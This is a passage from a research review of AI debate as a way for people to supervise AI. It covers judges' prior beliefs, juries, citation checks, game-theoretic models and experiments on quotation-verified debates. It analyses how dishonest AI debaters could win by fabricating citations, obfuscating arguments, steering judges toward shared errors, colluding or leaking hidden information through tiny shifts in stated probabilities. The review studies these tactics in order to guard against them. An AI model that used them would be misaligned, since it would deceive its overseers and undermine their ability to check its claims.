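| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | +5.0 |

In their summary, Rahman and colleagues report improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. These figures are the differences in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. Debate itself raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The difference was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate.

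The sceptics' gap of 4.7 points is not statistically significant (p = 0.2), and 2.7 points of it already existed before the sessions began. An analysis that accounted for repeated judgements by the same people also found no clear difference between the groups in how much debate helped compared with consultancy (p = 0.13).

Mainstream beliefs gave the judges only a small initial advantage. For example, one claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Someone who rightly believes that masks work could still get this wrong, because that belief doesn't imply that surgical masks work better than cloth ones.

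In the consultancy sessions, a single AI often talked people out of a correct belief. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer and the judge had started with the right one, mainstream judges switched in about 60 per cent of sessions and sceptics in 39 per cent. When the consultant was right and the judge wrong, mainstream judges switched in 78 per cent and sceptics in 72 per cent. The sceptics were therefore better at telling good advice from bad, perhaps because people who doubt official accounts of COVID-19 also doubted the AI. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreeing with the consultant often made judges resist, but by their figures judges switched in about 60 per cent of all such sessions.

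Debate was better at preserving correct beliefs than at correcting firmly held false ones. Among judges who started out right and at least 70 per cent confident, 13 per cent switched to the wrong answer after debate and 27 per cent after consultancy. Among those who were equally confident but wrong, debate corrected 33 per cent and consultancy 42 per cent, though the difference could be due to chance. Debate corrected 62 per cent of judges who were wrong but less than 40 per cent confident.

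Debate also left judges with more realistic confidence than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate. After consultancy they scored 0.335, which is worse than if they had always answered 50 per cent.

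### Balancing true and false starting beliefs

Most people had heard a lot about COVID-19 before the experiment. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten less familiar developments in science and technology and wrote a true and a false general statement about each, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound.

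They then wrote ten pairs of narrower statements under each general one. In the aircraft example, one true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. Its false counterpart was that the country had funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed will probably choose the false one.

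In each condition, about half the judges held the true general belief and half the false one. This mix let the researchers measure whether debate led judges toward the truth or away from it. If nearly all the judges had started with the true belief, a high score after the debate might only have reflected what they already knew, and if nearly all had started with the false one, there would have been few judges for debate to mislead. The researchers also compared each judge's answers to the narrower question before and after the debate.

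Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the narrower statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Neither copy knew what the judge believed. The study analysed 507 human judgements, and each participant saw only one debate or consultancy.

| What the judges did | Right before | Right after | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
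| Read a debate, before discussing it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | .118 |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with two AIs | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

The rise from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent probably overstates the benefit of debate. Guessing between two answers would give about 50 per cent, and the other groups started near that figure. The debate group's low starting figure was therefore probably due in part to bad luck, and some of the gain would have appeared if its members had guessed again.

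Going by the percentages, 53 of 92 judges were right after the debate, which is not clearly better than chance. Combining the three groups that read a debate, roughly 324 people in all, gives a better estimate. Their accuracy rose from about 48 to about 59 per cent, and the second figure is clearly above chance. A gain of about 10 points is therefore more believable than one of 16.

Even taken at face value, an accuracy of 57.6 per cent means that about 42 of every 100 verdicts were wrong. Developers who used these verdicts to train debaters would reward the false side in those debates. Keeping only confident verdicts would still leave many errors. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts given with at least 85 per cent confidence, they discarded 72 per cent of the judgements, and a quarter of the rest were still wrong.

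It is also unclear whether debate changed the judges' background beliefs or only their answers to the question debated. To test this, the researchers had another group read a debate on one narrow question and then answer a different question on the same topic. After the debate about American policy, for example, they might ask whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Of these judges, 58.4 per cent were right (95 per cent confidence interval 49 to 67). Carro and colleagues think the benefit carries over to related questions, but this result is also compatible with guessing.

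The results for AI judges were mixed. When models had no assigned belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though this could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The researchers also instructed models to hold either the true or the false general belief. Among models given the false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent.

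Instructing a model to hold a belief is a poor imitation of a person actually holding it. The models had to argue from an assigned viewpoint but give it up if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so the scores may partly reflect how each model handled that conflict. In Rahman and colleagues' study, by contrast, GPT-4o judges assigned the beliefs and backgrounds of human participants were right 78.5 per cent of the time after debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for the participants themselves.

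### The belief that the AI is usually right

Judges also bring beliefs about the AI itself. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the AI conference AAAI, studied people who knew that the AI they were judging was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The 106 participants answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from the invented language Lojban. They gave a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, another after seeing it, and a third after about 20 minutes of online research.

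Half the participants also received research guidelines that GPT-4 had written to help people check that particular answer. The guidelines made no significant difference to accuracy, which was 73 per cent with them and 74 per cent without (p = 0.19). When GPT-4 was wrong, specialists thought that only 39 per cent of its guidelines were likely to lead a non-specialist towards the right answer.

GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions, so people were no more accurate after their research than if they had accepted every answer unread.

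The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when the answers were wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. But some increase would be reasonable. Suppose a search exposes one in five wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by 0.8, or 1.25, which should raise a judge's confidence in an answer from 75 to about 79 per cent. Judges make a mistake if they treat finding nothing as strong evidence when they would probably have missed an error anyway.

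In a smaller preliminary experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues showed some participants one AI-written argument for each answer. The AI alone was right 75 per cent of the time. People who could chat with it were right 69 per cent of the time, and those who also saw the arguments were right 73 per cent. Neither experiment tested a debate in which the AIs reply to each other, so these results provide little evidence about the full procedure.

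The paper also reanalyses a 2022 experiment by Sam Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model answered more questions correctly than either did alone. On factual questions, people who ended up right sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who ended up wrong (5.6). Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

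A judge who answers from memory where possible and copies the AI otherwise can appear to be supervising it successfully. Suppose the judge knows the answers to 30 questions out of 100, and the AI is right on 70 per cent of any group of questions. The judge gets 30 right from memory and 49 of the other 70 by copying the AI. The total of 79 beats the AI's 70, although the judge has not found a flaw in any of the AI's arguments. The advantage disappears once the AI correctly answers every question the judge can answer from memory.

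### What a jury can correct

One judge's beliefs may be wrong, so it seems natural to ask several. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists people's differing prior beliefs among the causes of systematic error in the judgements used to train AI. It leaves open whether developers could reduce such errors by combining several people's judgements, giving more weight to confident ones, or letting people discuss a question first. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, names biased judgement and the limits of human expertise among five bottlenecks in supervising AI.

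In a separate 2026 paper, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata address "judge hacking" in debate, in which debaters learn to exploit a judge's errors. According to Carro and colleagues, the three show that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

The mathematical case for juries goes back to Condorcet in eighteenth-century France. Suppose each juror is right 60 per cent of the time and the jurors' errors are independent. The majority of a three-person jury is then right about 65 per cent of the time, and the majority of a 101-person jury about 98 per cent. One juror might misread a sentence and another misremember a fact, but such errors rarely affect most of the jury at once.

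If jurors are each right only 40 per cent of the time, the same arithmetic makes a majority of 101 wrong about 98 per cent of the time. Jurors can be this unreliable when most of them share a false belief about the subject. Twelve people who all learned from the same textbook that synthetic substances are harmful will tend to make the same mistake about the preservative, and adding a thirteenth person who learned from it won't help. If the jurors have forgotten the textbook, they may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

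A high average score can hide this problem. Suppose each juror is right 70 per cent of the time on nine questions out of ten, but only 20 per cent of the time on the tenth, because the jurors share a false belief. Each juror is then right 65 per cent of the time overall. A jury of 101 is almost always right on the nine and almost always wrong on the tenth, so it averages about 90 per cent. But a dishonest debater who can steer the argument towards questions like the tenth will win nearly every time. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris and his co-authors therefore consider it crucial to test juries on the worst claims an opponent could reach. The experiment by Carro and colleagues could not do this because it used fixed statements.

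Carro and colleagues tested voting by human panels, which they formed from answers they had already collected. A simple majority was right 43.1 per cent of the time before debate and 62.5 per cent after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, the figures were 45.8 and 65.3 per cent. After debate, weighting raised the number of correct panels only from 45 to 47 out of 72. Individual judges were right about 61 per cent of the time after debate, so most of the improvement came from reading the debate, and voting added little.

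These panels also had an advantage that real juries may lack, because about half the participants held the true general belief. At that rate, only about one in eight randomly chosen three-person panels would consist entirely of people who held the false belief. If 90 per cent of the public held the false belief, 73 per cent of panels would.

Discussion did not help the human judges. In the groups that talked after reading a debate, accuracy was 63.0 per cent before discussion and 62.2 per cent after. Among AI judges, discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven that combined different models and personas from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. Panels of seven copies of one model did slightly worse after discussion, and members with the right answer switched to a wrong majority's answer more often than members with the wrong answer switched to a right majority's. The mixed panels differed in both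 model and persona, so the experiment cannot show which difference helped.

A diverse jury can correct a common false belief only if some jurors do not hold it. Choosing jurors of different ages, occupations and political views may achieve this for a dispute about COVID-19, but people who differ in all those ways may still have learned the same mistake about food additives. Organisers would do better to ask jurors before the debate what they believe about the subject, as Rahman and Carro did, and to choose some who disagree. But they would need to know which beliefs to ask about, and they might hold the false one themselves.

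## How debate could expose a false appeal to authority

A debater gains by exposing an opponent's false citation, even one that a whole jury might accept. Whether this helps depends on how well the judge can assess the objection.

### Citation, challenge, reply and ruling

Suppose two AIs argue about the preservative, and the judge cannot look anything up.

1. The first AI says that the preservative is safe at 5 milligrams per kilogram a day and cites the trial of 240 volunteers.
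2. The second AI replies that no such trial exists.
3. The first AI insists that it does, and says that the second AI is lying.
4. The judge rules for one of them.

If training has taught both AIs only to win, each would say the same things whether or not the trial existed, so a judge who began at 50 per cent should stay there. Nothing changes if the second AI cites its own trial, in which the volunteers fell ill, and the first AI calls that one an invention too.

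Game theorists call such statements cheap talk because the speaker loses nothing by making them. *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT teaching notes (Wolitzky, 2024), gives zero-sum games as a case in which cheap talk is uninformative in every equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no player could do better by changing strategy alone. If some way of citing a trial made judges more likely to believe it, the first AI would cite invented trials that way too, and judges would do better to ignore how a trial is cited.

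The exchange becomes useful once the judge can open a single web page. The second AI can then point out that the first has given no link to the trial, and ask for one. The first AI can easily supply the link if the trial is real, but otherwise it has to link to some other paper, forge a page or make an excuse. The judge can therefore treat its reply as evidence about whether the trial is real.

An opponent can also tell the judge which citation to check. Suppose the first AI's case rests on 20 citations, one of them false, and the judge has time to check only one. A judge who picks at random will find the false one 5 per cent of the time. If the opponent knows which one it is and says so, the judge will nearly always find it.

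| Challenge | What would settle it | Who could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| The trial does not exist | The article or its database record | The AI that cited it |
| The article does not contain the quoted sentence | The cited page | Either AI |
| The trial was too short to support the claim | The article's account of its methods | Either AI |
| Staff left 31 headaches out of the records | The volunteers or nurses | Usually neither AI |

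The judge can reasonably expect the AI that cites a paper to produce it, since nobody can display a missing one. This rule doesn't help the judge assess the challenge about the headaches. The second AI may be right about them, but the judge has only its word, and a dishonest opponent could make the same accusation against any trial.

### When interested parties bring out the truth

The economists Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common view that competition between people who each want a particular decision gives the decision maker all the relevant information. They considered verifiable information, which a party can withhold but cannot falsify.

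Sometimes a judge can learn the truth from a single interested party. Suppose the preservative's manufacturer has a certified count of the volunteers who had headaches, which it can show or withhold but not alter. The judge knows that it has the count and that it wants approval. A manufacturer with a count of zero will show it, so the judge can infer from silence that there was at least one headache. A manufacturer with a count of one will then also show it, to avoid being mistaken for one with a worse count. The same reasoning applies to two headaches, then three, until only a manufacturer with the worst possible count has nothing to gain by showing it. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker thinks strategically and is well informed about the relevant facts and what the parties want.

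A more trusting judge might take silence to mean there was nothing to report. A rival who has the same count and wants the preservative banned would show the judge the count whenever it was high. Milgrom and Roberts find that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for the decision maker to be knowledgeable or strategic. Debate fits this case well, because one side wins exactly when the other loses. If the rival also sold the preservative, both companies would keep quiet about a high count, and the trusting judge would learn nothing.

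For this reasoning to carry over to AI debate, several things have to be true:

- a debater cannot pass off a false document as a real one;
- at least one debater has each important fact and can show it to the judge;
- that debater gains by showing it;
- the judge understands what the fact means for the question.

A fabricated citation violates the first condition. Looking up the work restores that condition only for whether the work exists. The deleted headaches violate the second condition because neither AI knows about them. Opposed interests help meet the third, at least for facts relevant to the verdict.

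A debater can make most false statements, but at some risk. *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) models this situation. Two senders with opposed interests know the truth, and each reports privately to a decision maker who must choose between two options. A truthful report carries no penalty, and the penalty for a false report grows with its distance from the truth.

Suppose the judge should approve the preservative if its true safe dose is at least 5 milligrams. Each AI gains 3 points for winning and loses 1 point for each milligram it exaggerates. Neither will exaggerate by more than 3 milligrams, because a bigger lie would lose it more points than winning would gain. If the AI that wants approval reports a safe dose of 9 milligrams, the judge can infer that the true figure is at least 6 and approve. If it reports 7, the true figure could be as low as 4, so the judge has to consider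 the opponent's report as well.

Vaccari finds equilibria in which the decision maker always chooses correctly, but they depend on strange beliefs. The decision maker must suppose, when a report is unexpected, that a sender deliberately damaged its own case. Under more natural assumptions, both senders sometimes tell the truth and sometimes exaggerate, so the decision maker is only partly informed and sometimes chooses wrongly. If both senders lose about as much by lying and neither starts with an advantage, the decision maker does best to follow the more extreme report. Making one sender lose more by lying also makes the other reveal more.

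Debaters speak in turn and hear each other, unlike Vaccari's senders. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) studies this kind of public consultation and finds that consulting senders one after another is efficient and robust to collusion when their interests conflict. But when their interests are fairly closely aligned, there are always situations in which they can agree beforehand on how to persuade the decision maker. Debates between two copies of one model therefore call for care, because the copies may share aims that the debate's rewards do not cancel.

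### When a false citation does not pay

Developers can make lying costly by penalising debaters for false citations during training. Suppose a false citation gains a debater *g* if nobody checks it and costs the debater *L* if the judge catches it. The judge checks each citation with probability *p*, and every check gives the right answer. On average the false citation is worth (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*, so it does not pay if

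*pL* > (1 − *p*)*g*, which is the same as *p* > *g*/(*g* + *L*).

| Gain if unchecked (*g*) | Loss if caught (*L*) | Share of citations the judge must check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | more than 50% |
| 1 | 4 | more than 20% |
| 1 | 9 | more than 10% |
| 1 | 99 | more than 1% |

A large penalty therefore seems to let the judge do very little checking. But real checks make mistakes, and the penalty then falls on honest debaters too. Let *s* be the share of false citations that a check catches, and *f* the share of real ones that it wrongly fails. If real citations bring the same gain and carry the same penalty, false citations do not pay but real ones do when

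*pf* < *g*/(*g* + *L*) < *ps*.

This is possible only if *s* is larger than *f*, meaning the check flags false citations more often than real ones. HalRef, one of the lookup tools Badalova and Mayr tested, did not meet this condition, so any penalty based on its warnings would have discouraged real citations more than false ones.

RefChecker, another of those tools, flagged 97 per cent of problem references and 51 per cent of valid ones. With *g* = 1 and *L* = 9, a judge using it would have to check more than about 10 per cent of citations to deter false ones, but fewer than about 20 per cent to keep real ones worthwhile. Checking 30 per cent would teach honest debaters to stop citing anything. Even at 15 per cent, a real citation would be worth only about 0.24 points on average instead of 1. The obvious remedy is to penalise a citation only after a person has confirmed that it is false.

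The judge has to check more citations when each check is likely to miss a false one. In Verma's legal test, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37 per cent of wrong page numbers in court opinions. At that rate, with *L* = 9, the judge would have to check about 27 per cent of citations to make such errors unprofitable. With *L* = 1, the judge would need to catch more than half of the errors, which would be impossible even if every citation were checked.

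### Putting the challenger at risk too

An opponent who loses nothing by being wrong will challenge every citation. The National Speech and Debate Association, which runs school competitions in the United States, has long had a rule that discourages this. A debater may stop a round and formally accuse the other side of an offence such as citing evidence that does not exist. The judge then examines the evidence, and the accused side loses the round if the accusation is correct, while the accuser loses if the evidence is sound.

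Suppose the judge always decides these challenges correctly. A debater who challenges a citation then wins with a probability equal to its confidence that the citation is false, so it should challenge only if that confidence is higher than its chance of winning by carrying on. The rule therefore restrains a debater who is ahead much more than one who is behind. A debater with an 80 per cent chance of winning has to be more than 80 per cent sure that the citation is false, but one with a 10 per cent chance has reason to stop the debate with a challenge when it is only 11 per cent sure.

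Losing the debate is also a weak penalty for a debater that expects to lose anyway. Suppose the AI defending the wrong answer has a 20 per cent chance of winning honestly, and a 60 per cent chance if it uses a false citation that nobody checks. It could gain 40 percentage points and lose only 20, so the judge would have to check more than two-thirds of citations to deter it. Its opponent, defending the right answer, might raise its chance of winning from 80 to 90 per cent with an unchecked false citation. Checking just over 11 per cent of citations would deter that AI, because it would risk 80 points to gain 10.

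The threat of losing is therefore weakest for the debater with the most reason to lie. Developers could penalize lying more heavily than an ordinary defeat, and could keep the game zero-sum by giving the opponent whatever the liar loses. Larger penalties would do more harm when a check wrongly rejected a real citation, so the checks would need to be more accurate.

### Debate with an oracle

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that a judge can settle a very long argument by using a trusted oracle, such as human judgement or a search result, to check one disputed step. The debate is doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) set out a version for questions that can get different answers each time they are asked.

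One step in a long argument about the preservative might be the question of whether a reader would say that a passage supports a claim. Readers differ, so the correct answer to that question is a probability.

1. Debater A states the probability that the answer is yes, for example 0.7.
2. If debater B accepts this figure, the two together draw a random number that neither controls. With a figure of 0.7, the draw makes the answer yes seven times in ten, and the debate moves to the next step.
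3. If B objects, the debate stops there. The judge puts that one question to the oracle many times and compares the share of yes answers with A's figure.
4. A loses if the two differ by more than a set margin, and B loses if they don't.

If B never objects, the answer at the last step becomes the verdict.

The number of times the judge must ask the question does not depend on how many steps the argument has. It depends on *K*, which measures how strongly the final answer reacts to small changes along the way:

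repeats = 192*d*² × log 100, where *d* is 150*K*, rounded up.

With *K* = 1 this comes to about 20 million repeats. Mathematicians often choose constants to make a proof easy rather than to make a procedure practical, and no judge would put the same question to 20 million readers. The proof shows that one disputed step can stand in for a whole argument, but not that people could run this version.

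As with a jury, asking many readers removes their independent mistakes but not a mistake they all share. The model assumes that the oracle's replies are independent, even when the judge repeats a question, so asking a new reader each time fits it better than asking one reader again. If the shared error is *b* and individual errors vary around it with a standard deviation of σ, the average of *n* replies has

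expected squared error = *b*² + σ²/*n*.

Suppose the true safe dose is 5 milligrams, but every reader learned it from a handbook that misprints it as 8. Their answers vary around 8 with a standard deviation of 2 milligrams. One reader will typically be wrong by about 3.6 milligrams, and the average of 100 readers by about 3.0. Asking a million readers would bring the average very close to 8.

A forged database record has the same effect, because the judge will find it every time they search, and it then counts as correct under the theorem.

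### What the judge must get right

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relies on a similar distinction between random and shared errors. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, which here is AI research inside an AI company. In the edited version that UK AISI published online, the researchers expect random human errors to average out during training, so they worry only about systematic errors, such as when a claim plays on people's biases or emotions.

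Human judges are too slow to rule on every training debate, so the plan uses an AI simulation of them. The argument therefore requires limits on how far human judgements systematically depart from reality and on how far the simulation systematically departs from human judgements. A simulation that faithfully copied people would also copy their belief in a forged trial.

UK AISI suggests measuring the human errors with trial debates. In mathematics, researchers can compare people's verdicts with the right answers, though people may make different errors in other subjects. When no answer key is available, researchers can only check whether the verdicts look reasonable or show known biases. No one knows how low the rate of systematic error must be, either. UK AISI expects getting good human input to be among the hardest parts of the plan, and suggests that debaters might be allowed to block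 claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. In the preservative example, an honest AI could then block an argument that depends on the judge's fear of synthetic substances.

The sketch also assumes that an opponent can find the flaws in a false argument. Researchers call an argument obfuscated when finding its mistake would take more computation than either debater can manage, even though both may know there is one. For example, an AI could base its argument on figures from 3,000 papers, with a few of the figures wrong. If the opponent can say only that some figures must be wrong, the judge has nothing to look up. The UK researchers hope to avoid this problem with a newer form of debate, in which one AI breaks its argument into claims and the other gives each a probability. That form also assumes that small changes in the probabilities do not alter the final answer.

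Zhang and colleagues study a person questioning a single AI, without an opponent. Unlike the oracle-based theories, theirs allows for the person carrying out a check wrongly. Anyone who applies their method has to supply limits on two error rates:

- how often a check, carried out correctly, would still pass a false claim (*q*);
- how often the person carries out the check incorrectly (1 − *c*, where *c* is the lowest acceptable rate of correct checks).

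Together these limit how often a false claim can pass one check to

1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The judge starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by this figure after each check the claim passes. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 5 per cent, the judge accepts the claim only when the score reaches 20 and rejects it as soon as a check fails.

If a schedule breaks one of its 100 requirements, checking a requirement at random misses the problem 99 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an organiser who carries out 90 per cent of checks correctly would need more than 300 passes. The same arithmetic applies to a report with one false citation among 100. If an opponent could always point to the false citation, *q*, the chance of checking the wrong one, would fall to zero. Each pass would then multiply the score by 10, so two passes would be enough, provided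 that the second check was still 90 per cent reliable after the first had missed the error.

Making fewer checks also protects true claims, because the judge can make a mistake at each one. If the judge is 90 per cent reliable on each check and the AI always answers adequately, a true claim has a guaranteed 81 per cent chance (0.9²) of surviving two checks. After 300 checks, the guaranteed chance is practically zero. An opponent who directs the judge to the right place can therefore make the judge less likely both to accept a false claim and to reject a true one. But a dishonest opponent could direct the judge to 99 sound citations and away from the false one.

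The limits on both error rates are difficult to establish because they have to hold at every point in the conversation, against an AI that adapts its answers and may present accurate information in a way that makes checking harder. A person's average success rate is not enough, because the AI might steer them towards the checks that people get wrong. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations only with language models, so they did not measure human checking. They also acknowledge that checking a retrieved source "says nothing about whether the source is correct".

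### True statements and a correct verdict

A judge can rule correctly in a debate where every citation is genuine and still come away with beliefs that nobody tested. In an example from Holland and colleagues, a debater can prove that a bridge is unsafe by choosing evidence that also suggests its maintenance was neglected, a question the judge was not asked to consider.

The same thing could happen with the preservative. Suppose eight genuine trials, each testing one company's product, show that it really is unsafe. The second AI cites only the two trials of Company A's product. The judge rightly concludes that the preservative is unsafe, and may also come to think that Company A is unusually careless. The opponent has a reason to raise facts that could change the verdict, but no reason to mention the other six trials, because they would only strengthen the case that the preservative is unsafe.

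Holland and colleagues use a simple calculation to show that a correct answer can carry extra information. A computer searches two equal sections of a list for any marked item and reports where it found one. One section contains three times as many marked items as the other. Every answer is correct, but three times out of four the reported item is in the section with more marked items. Each answer therefore gives an observer evidence about which section has more, with a likelihood ratio of 3, although the task was only to find a marked item.

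They then consider a debater that uses this freedom deliberately in the oracle protocol. At every step, debater A raises its stated probability by a small amount Δ if some hidden claim is true and lowers it by Δ if false. If Δ is less than 1/(16*d*), the shift is too small for an honest opponent to challenge successfully. A's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the correct probability of a yes verdict. The information the judge could extract from the transcript about the hidden claim grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until most of it is revealed.

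The theorem covers only very small shifts. With *K* = 1, Δ must be below 1/2,400, so Δ² times the number of steps reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. A debater writing in ordinary language has far more freedom, since it can choose which trials to mention and in what order, but the theorem does not measure the effect of those choices. It measures how much the judge could learn, not how much the judge notices or whether the judge ends up believing something false.

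As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent object to a persistent drift in A's figures as well as to a single inaccurate one. The judge averages A's errors over a run of steps, so small errors in the same direction add up while random ones tend to cancel. Over 100 steps, this can expose an average error a tenth the size needed to object successfully to one step. In their theorem, a debater without a hidden aim still wins at least 60 per cent of the time when it is right, while one that keeps shifting its figures by enough wins less than 1 per cent of the time.

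This protection requires more work from the judge, and smaller shifts still go undetected. A debater could also raise some figures and lower others according to a code, which would keep the average error near zero. The test would also miss the AI that cited only Company A's trials, because it checks for inaccurate figures and both citations were accurate.

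## What debate experiments have found about unverifiable evidence

In theory, debate requires a judge who can confirm or reject an argument's final claim. The first experiments in which debate clearly helped human judges came close to meeting this condition, because all the evidence came from one short story and software marked every genuine quotation from it.

### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

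In these experiments, the debaters read a science fiction story and argued for opposing answers to a question about it. The judge saw only the question, the two answers and what the debaters wrote. The researchers used this difference in knowledge to imitate a person supervising an AI that knows more. Because the stories were fiction, judges could almost never guess the answer from what they already knew.

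Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited human debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The debating website highlighted quotations in yellow, so the judge knew they matched the story word for word. Debaters could write anything in the rest of the turn. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, then either stopped or accepted a small scoring penalty to hear more.

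In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI models debate similar questions. Debaters marked their quotations, and a program labelled each one as verified if it exactly matched text in the story and unverified if it didn't. The researchers told the judges to trust only verified quotations.

| Who argued | Who judged | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
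|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | People | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | People | 88% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | AI models | 76% | 54% |

Without hearing any arguments, people in the 2024 experiment were right 60 per cent of the time and AI judges 48 per cent. An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5 per cent of the time.

The ten-point gap between human debaters and human consultants was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues also added consultancy partway through the study, so the two procedures had slightly different participants. The result is more believable because Khan's team found a gap of the same size with new judges and AI debaters.

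In 2023, debate probably showed no benefit with GPT-4 because the model argued badly. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as human debaters did, and it often repeated quotations. It was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges questioning a GPT-4 consultant were right 87 per cent of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74 per cent of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived their judges 40 per cent of the time.

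Judges did better with human debaters than with human consultants, even though the debaters revealed less of the story. Debaters revealed 3.5 per cent of it on average, and consultants 5.8 per cent. Michael's team suggests that a claim becomes more credible when an opponent who knows the story fails to refute it. A consultant has no opponent and so has to support more claims with quotations.

Labelling a quotation as verified helps only if the judge pays attention to the label. The AI judges in the 2024 experiment at first tended to ignore verified quotations in favour of unverified ones, so the researchers had to rewrite the judges' instructions.

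Debaters can also leave out evidence even when their quotations are verified. Michael's team reviewed the wrong verdicts, about 25 for each procedure. In 52 per cent of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46 per cent of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had not presented important evidence when it was needed. In a quarter of those debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other's lies.

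Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AIs were, for example by having a model write several drafts of an argument and use the most convincing one. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. In debate, being more persuasive helped the side with the right answer more. This may be because the story contained better quotations for that side, and the program prevented the other side from passing off invented quotations as genuine. If so, the advantage might shrink in a debate where both sides could invent evidence.

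### Why a quotation from a story is easier to trust than a citation

Judges in these experiments did not have to check most of what they would normally check about a citation. The researchers had supplied the source, so it existed, and software confirmed the quoted words. Judges also did not have to ask whether the source was reliable, because a story cannot be wrong about its own plot in the way that a report of a medical trial can be wrong about its volunteers. They only had to decide whether the passage supported the answer.

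The opponent also had the full text of the story, so if one debater quoted a character's promise, the other could quote the next page, where the character broke it. By contrast, a debater citing the open web can choose from a vast number of pages, and the opponent may not have read the relevant ones or be able to get past a paywall. Finding a quote's exact words on the web shows only that some page contains them, and the debater might have written that page.

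Debate may have helped in the story experiments partly because the debaters found useful passages for the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions. In three, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, and a tool checked their quotations. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and university-level science, the judge had the same information as the debaters. All the judges were AI models.

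Judges did better after a debate than after a consultancy on all nine sets. When an article was hidden from the judges, they also did better after a debate than when they answered alone, but no better than judges who could read the article. When nothing was hidden, judges weaker than the debaters did little or no better after a debate than when they answered alone.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably easy to beat, because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. They therefore also let the AI choose which answer to defend. In consultancy, judges accepted the AI's choice just as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent still helped, because judges in debate were much better at rejecting a wrong choice and only slightly worse at accepting a right one.

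### A judge who can ask a few factual questions

Outside experiments, a judge can usually check some claims but not all. In April 2026, a researcher tested how this limited checking affects a judge. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-length descriptions of three fictional worlds, including their governments and history. The experiment used 106 questions about these worlds, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a state's economic position relative to its rival's.

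Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge, which could not read the description, was either another copy of the same model or a smaller one with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. It could make a limited number of queries to an oracle, a further copy of the 70B model. In each query, the judge picked a factual assertion from the debate and asked whether the description supported it. The oracle could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

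The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest side won.

| Queries allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | Not tested |

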